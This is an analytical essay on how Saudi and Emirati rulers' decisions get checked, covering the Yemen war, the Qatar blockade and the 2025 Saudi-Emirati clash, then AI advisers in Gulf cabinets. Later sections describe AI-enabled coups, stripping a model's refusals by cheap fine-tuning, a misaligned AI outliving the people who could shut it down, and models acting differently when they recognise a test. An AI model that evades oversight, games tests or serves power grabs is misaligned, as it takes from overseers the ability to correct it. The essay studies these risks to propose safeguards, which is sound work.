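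The truce held for about four years. On July 13, 2026, a Saudi airstrike hit the runway at Sanaa to stop an Iranian plane bringing home a Houthi delegation, according to AP's *A blocked Iranian flight to Yemen set off Houthis’ latest spiral* (2026). The Houthis had turned down a flight on another airline, so they share responsibility for what followed. Gulf Times' *Yemen war can end 'tomorrow' if Houthis come to the table* (2026) reports that by late November they were about 60 kilometers from Aden, the government's interim capital, and were attacking Saudi landmarks every week, including office towers in Riyadh. On November 30 they announced a seven-point ceasefire proposal and said Riyadh had not yet replied, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Houthis offer ceasefire proposal to Saudi Arabia* (2026).

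Going to war in 2015 may not have been a mistake, since even the prince's rivals wanted a response, but keeping the same aims after the war stalled is easier to fault.

### The blockade of Qatar

On June 5, 2017, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar and closed their airspace and ports to it. Saudi Arabia also shut Qatar's only land border. The four countries accused Qatar of supporting terrorism and later sent it 13 demands, which included closing the broadcaster Al Jazeera.

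Before that, on May 24, hackers posted invented remarks by Qatar's emir on the website of its state news agency, and Saudi and Emirati media kept reporting them as real after Qatar denied them. The Washington Post later reported, citing US intelligence officials, that senior Emirati officials had discussed the hack the day before it happened. The UAE denied any role. If the report is right, the forgery fooled the public but not the rulers, who already wanted a confrontation. A convincing fake could still do harm at a court where nobody wants to tell the ruler that his evidence against an enemy is false.

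People in the Gulf had little freedom to object to the blockade of Qatar. Within days of its start, the UAE's attorney general announced that expressing sympathy for Qatar could bring up to 15 years in prison. In September 2017 Saudi authorities detained Salman al-Awda, a cleric with millions of followers, shortly after he welcomed news of a possible reconciliation. In Washington, President Trump praised the blockade while his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, asked the four states to ease it.

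Qatar used its gas wealth to support its banks and brought in food through Turkey, Iran and Oman. The blockade did not force Qatar to give in, but it did little harm to the Saudi and Emirati leaders, so they had no urgent reason to end it. Kuwait and the United States mediated an agreement that the parties signed on January 5, 2021, three years and seven months after the blockade began. Qatar had not publicly accepted any of the 13 demands. Joe Biden, who had been very critical of Saudi Arabia, was about to become US president, which probably helped persuade Riyadh to agree.

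### When one monarchy checked the other

The fastest correction came from a neighbor. In early December 2025 the Southern Transitional Council (STC), a Yemeni separatist group that the UAE had trained and funded, captured the oil-rich governorate of Hadhramaut from Saudi-backed forces. The STC soon controlled effectively all of the former South Yemen, according to *Yemen After the Saudi-Emirati Split* (Dahlgren 2026).

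On December 30, Saudi aircraft struck the port of Mukalla, targeting what Riyadh called an Emirati arms shipment for the separatists. The UAE said the vehicles were for its own forces. It then withdrew its remaining personnel from Yemen, "of its own volition" according to the announcement (Nawar, *Saudi Arabia and UAE Clash Over Yemen Situation*, 2026). By January 9, the separatists had lost most of their gains and the STC had reportedly dissolved itself (Sergie, *Saudi tightens grip on Yemen, deepening rift with UAE*, 2026). Its leader, Aidarous al-Zubaidi, escaped by ship with an Emirati drone providing surveillance (Los Angeles Times, *Emirati rescue, Saudi fury*, 2026).

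| Decision | Who made it | What changed course | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention in Yemen, March 2015 | Mohammed bin Salman, with the king's approval | Stalemate, attacks on Saudi oil, less US support | 7 years to a truce, which collapsed in 2026 |
| Blockade of Qatar, June 2017 | Leaders of four states | Kuwaiti and US mediation | 3 years and 7 months |
| Separatist offensive, December 2025 | Disputed: Riyadh says Abu Dhabi pressed the STC to act | Saudi airstrikes and Saudi-backed ground forces | About 1 month |

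Saudi Arabia acted quickly because the offensive threatened its own border and it had an air force to respond with. It would have no such reason to stop the UAE from buying too many chips or trusting a faulty adviser. Bombing an ally's cargo to change its leader's mind is also dangerous. Emirati leaders, who lost a client, may not agree that Riyadh corrected a mistake.

The rivalry between Saudi Arabia and the UAE has also eased. Mansour bin Zayed met Mohammed bin Salman in Riyadh on September 29, 2026. Days later, the Giants Brigades, a Yemeni force that the UAE had built up, helped retake positions on the Red Sea coast with Saudi air support, according to *Southern Separatist Fighters Are Driving Saudi Gains Against the Houthis* (Al Salah, 2026). Yemeni government forces gave up some of that ground in November. Because the two governments need each other against the Houthis, they are less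 likely to challenge each other's choices.

### Relatives, security chiefs and ministries

The Saudi princes who might have restrained Mohammed bin Salman in 2015 no longer can. The National Guard was originally meant to protect the royal family from coup plots in the regular army (Al-Monitor, 2017). When the king dismissed its commander, Mutaib, the family lost someone who could also have protected dissenting princes. In Abu Dhabi, the president's brothers have kept their posts, and the UAE pulled most of its troops out of Yemen almost three years before the Saudi truce. This may mean that Abu Dhabi reverses bad decisions faster, but it had also secured more of what it wanted in Yemen, through local allies it continued to fund.

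A security chief could refuse an order. The Saudi defense minister is now the crown prince's brother Khalid, and the heads of the interior ministry and the National Guard are younger princes who rose under King Salman. None has an independent following like Mutaib's. The king has also removed commanders in wartime. In August 2020 he dismissed Prince Fahd bin Turki, who led the coalition's forces in Yemen, and ordered a corruption investigation. A chief who thinks an AI system has misread a threat can still tell the crown prince privately, and probably has better access to him than most ministers.

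Ministries can show a ruler what a decision costs, but that may not change it. Saudi Arabia kept fighting in Yemen even though the war cost tens of billions of dollars while the government was cutting its budget. The government reversed course much faster when citizens felt the loss themselves. In September 2016 it cut allowances for public employees, who make up a large share of working Saudis. People complained online, some called for protests, and the king restored the allowances in April 2017. Officials credited better budget results, but the episode suggests that even a ruler who needs no one's consent watches for discontent. The government would soon drop an AI adviser that cut every Saudi's pay, but it might keep one that wasted the same money on data centers, because citizens would feel that loss less directly.

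### Lenders, Washington and the next ruler

Creditors did not restrain the war either. In October 2016, 19 months after the war began, Saudi Arabia sold $17.5 billion of bonds in its first big international issue, and investors had placed orders for about $67 billion. They wanted to know whether the kingdom could repay them, and its oil meant that it could. A shortage of money did help shrink NEOM, but only after years of spending. Abu Dhabi has far more savings per citizen, so it can ignore lenders for longer.

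The United States had more influence over the Yemen war because the coalition relied on its weapons, intelligence and refueling. The journalist Robin Wright wrote in *The New Yorker* that the intervention took Washington largely by surprise. Washington then chose to support it. *How the United States Could Have Prevented the Yemen War* (Minor, 2024) draws on more than 70 interviews and identifies three moments when the US could have prevented or limited the war. The last was in 2015, when it could have attached conditions to its support that kept the coalition from pursuing its most ambitious aims. Minor's claims about what would have happened can't be tested, but her explanation of why the US didn't act is easier to check. She argues that officials had very little time, relied on outdated assumptions, and put the Iran nuclear deal and relations with Riyadh ahead of Yemen's stability.

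In 2026 the US government knew more in advance and objected less. *Hanging by a thread* (The National, 2026) cites a US source who said Saudi Arabia had briefed the Americans before the July strikes on Sanaa airport. The State Department said the US "stands firmly with Saudi Arabia." The US can refuse to supply weapons or chips, but it would do so only if its officials thought the ruler was wrong.

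Succession can end an adviser's influence in a day. In 2016 many Saudis saw it as a check on Mohammed bin Salman, because his cousin Mohammed bin Nayef was next in line and could have dismissed him. The king replaced bin Nayef as heir with Mohammed bin Salman the following year, and the next chance for succession to act as a check may be decades away. In Abu Dhabi, a change of ruler might not remove an AI adviser, since Crown Prince Khaled already runs his Executive Council with an agentic AI platform.

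### Surveillance and detention of critics

A prince or minister who doubts an AI adviser needs to talk to someone about it, but in both countries he has reason to worry that he is being monitored. Reuters reported in January 2019 that more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives had worked on Project Raven, a hacking operation for the UAE. From 2016 they used a tool called Karma to break into iPhones, in some cases without the owner clicking on anything. Their targets included Qatar's emir and the Yemeni activist Tawakkol Karman. They also spied on Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights campaigner who has been in prison since 2017.

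Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, can copy a phone's messages and turn on its microphone. In 2018 the Canadian research group Citizen Lab concluded with high confidence that an operator linked to Saudi Arabia had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident who was in contact with Jamal Khashoggi. NSO denied that its product had any role in Khashoggi's murder. In 2021 the High Court in London found that agents of Dubai's ruler, Mohammed bin Rashid, had probably used Pegasus on his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers, with his express or implied authority. He denied it. If a ruler's agents hacked a member of his own family, people in other ruling families have reason to assume that their own ruler's agents might hack them too.

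Detention has silenced people whose job was to check numbers. Essam al-Zamil, a Saudi economist, publicly questioned the valuation officials claimed for Aramco. The authorities arrested him in September 2017, and prosecutors later brought terrorism charges. Aramco's 2019 listing valued it at $1.7 trillion, below the $2 trillion the crown prince had wanted. The case could deter an economist today from saying that Humain's forecasts are too high.

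Rulers learn some things from surveillance. Officials who won't criticize a project to the crown prince may criticize it to each other, and a security service that reads their messages could pass the criticism on to him. But officials who know their messages are read stop writing such criticism, so the service gradually loses this information.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, describes how AI could remove a more basic check on leaders. Anyone seizing power by force or fraud has always needed many helpers, such as soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse, stall or leak. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need them.

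The paper describes three dangers. A leader could staff an army or bureaucracy with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could build an AI system that appears to serve the state but secretly serves its maker. And a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it to plan attacks or influence the public too effectively for anyone to resist.

Some arithmetic shows why numbers matter here. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 50 people, and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing or exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is

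$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

Suppose an order requires 50 people to carry it out, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64 percent. If AI agents that always obey replace 40 of them, it drops to $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18 percent. The 2 percent is invented, and people rarely act independently, since one refusal can encourage others.

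Lori Stroud, who had worked for the US National Security Agency, was a helper of this kind in Project Raven. She told Reuters that she objected when she found Americans among the targets. She lost her access, went home and talked to the FBI. Her objection was a limited safeguard, since she had already helped to spy on others, but the public knows about the program in large part because of her account. A software agent doing her job would have objected only if someone had given it a reason to.

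The published projects in the UAE's agentic program concern permits, public services, government paperwork and Cabinet analysis, not the uses described as dangerous in the paper. No announcement puts AI agents in charge of arrests or troops, and the products TACTICA showed to the defense minister were decision-support tools. A hereditary ruler also doesn't need a coup to take power, because he inherits it.

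Using AI agents in place of clerks could also remove a check on smaller decisions. If someone senior wanted to cancel the residence permits of a critic's family today, a clerk would handle the file and might delay it, warn the family or tell a reporter. An agent would finish it in seconds. The loss may be slight, because most clerks would comply, and many are foreigners whose own residence depends on their jobs. An agent's log could even provide better evidence than a clerk's phone call, if anyone outside the chain of command could read it.

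AI systems can also refuse orders, because developers train them to turn down some requests. When one model does the work of 1,000 clerks, its refusal stops all of that work. But a government with its own copy of an openly released model can remove the refusals with further training. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing.

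A ruler who replaced his guards and officials with AI would face less risk from his cousins but more from the AI, because he would have dismissed the people who might have shut it down if it turned out to be misaligned.

### Is the Gulf the wrong place to look?

A skeptic could accept all of this and still argue that other leaders deserve more attention. The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's consent. Xi Jinping leads China's ruling party and its armed forces, and his presidency has had no term limit since 2018. China also builds AI models much closer to the frontier than Falcon or ALLaM. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI direct the training of the most capable models, so a misaligned system that sought influence would already be inside their companies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are themselves mainly worried about frontier AI projects and powerful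 states.

Checks on AI companies can fail quickly too. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, which forced the board to reinstate him five days later. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

The objection is mostly right about how the dangers rank. If capturing a superpower's leader would do 50 times as much harm as capturing a Gulf ruler, the two risks would be equal only if capture were 50 times as likely in the Gulf, and no evidence supports a ratio like that. Xi's case is the hardest to answer because he commands great power and few people can refuse him.

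The Gulf is still worth studying regardless of the ranking. The UAE has given AI a formal place in its Cabinet, so it will meet the practical problems of AI advice earlier than most governments, and others may copy its procedures. Its rulers also invest in the American companies and host their chips, so a captured prince could affect decisions in California. And the remedies are easy for a small, rich government that can adopt a new rule in one meeting.

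### Safeguards and their limits

The easiest remedy is for the Cabinet to put each major proposal to models from different developers, give each model different files, and have officials look into every disagreement. This would help more than adding advisers built on one model, but less than it might seem. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to make especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. At least one of the Cabinet's sources should therefore be something other than a language model, such as payment records or a site inspection.

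Ministers could also write down their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, and the secretariat could keep both. A later review would show how often the system changed their minds and whether it was right. In a state that jails critics, however, the record would also show who disagreed with the ruler. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence service set up a unit whose job is to argue against the prevailing assessment. This partly gets around the fear of dissent, because an official who is ordered to disagree is safer than one who volunteers to. But the ruler still has to read the objections, and colleagues may come to treat them as a formality.

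Outside testers could examine the Cabinet AI Advisor before each major update. They would need access to its instructions, approved sources and underlying model. They could submit pairs of proposals that differ only in which prince backs them, or in whether they would buy more computing power, and compare the recommendations. Thousands of invented pairs would reveal a slight bias that a few dozen real decisions could not. A foreign body such as the UK AI Security Institute would have less to fear from a bad result than an Emirati agency, but the UAE may not want a foreign government's staff to see how its Cabinet works. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. The results would need to reach more than one member of the ruling family, because a single sponsor of the system could suppress them.

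A developer such as OpenAI or Microsoft could supply a model for Cabinet work under a contract that requires independent tests, preserved logs and prompt updates, and forbids using the model against critics. Microsoft's agreement with G42 shows that an Emirati royal company will accept binding terms and arbitration in London when it wants the technology enough. To enforce the contract, the developer would have to detect a breach, which is difficult on servers the government controls, and be willing to anger a customer who may also be a shareholder. A ruler who disliked the terms could use an open model instead. If he accepted them, a few executives abroad could switch off part of his government, and his Cabinet would have good reason to ask who oversees those executives.
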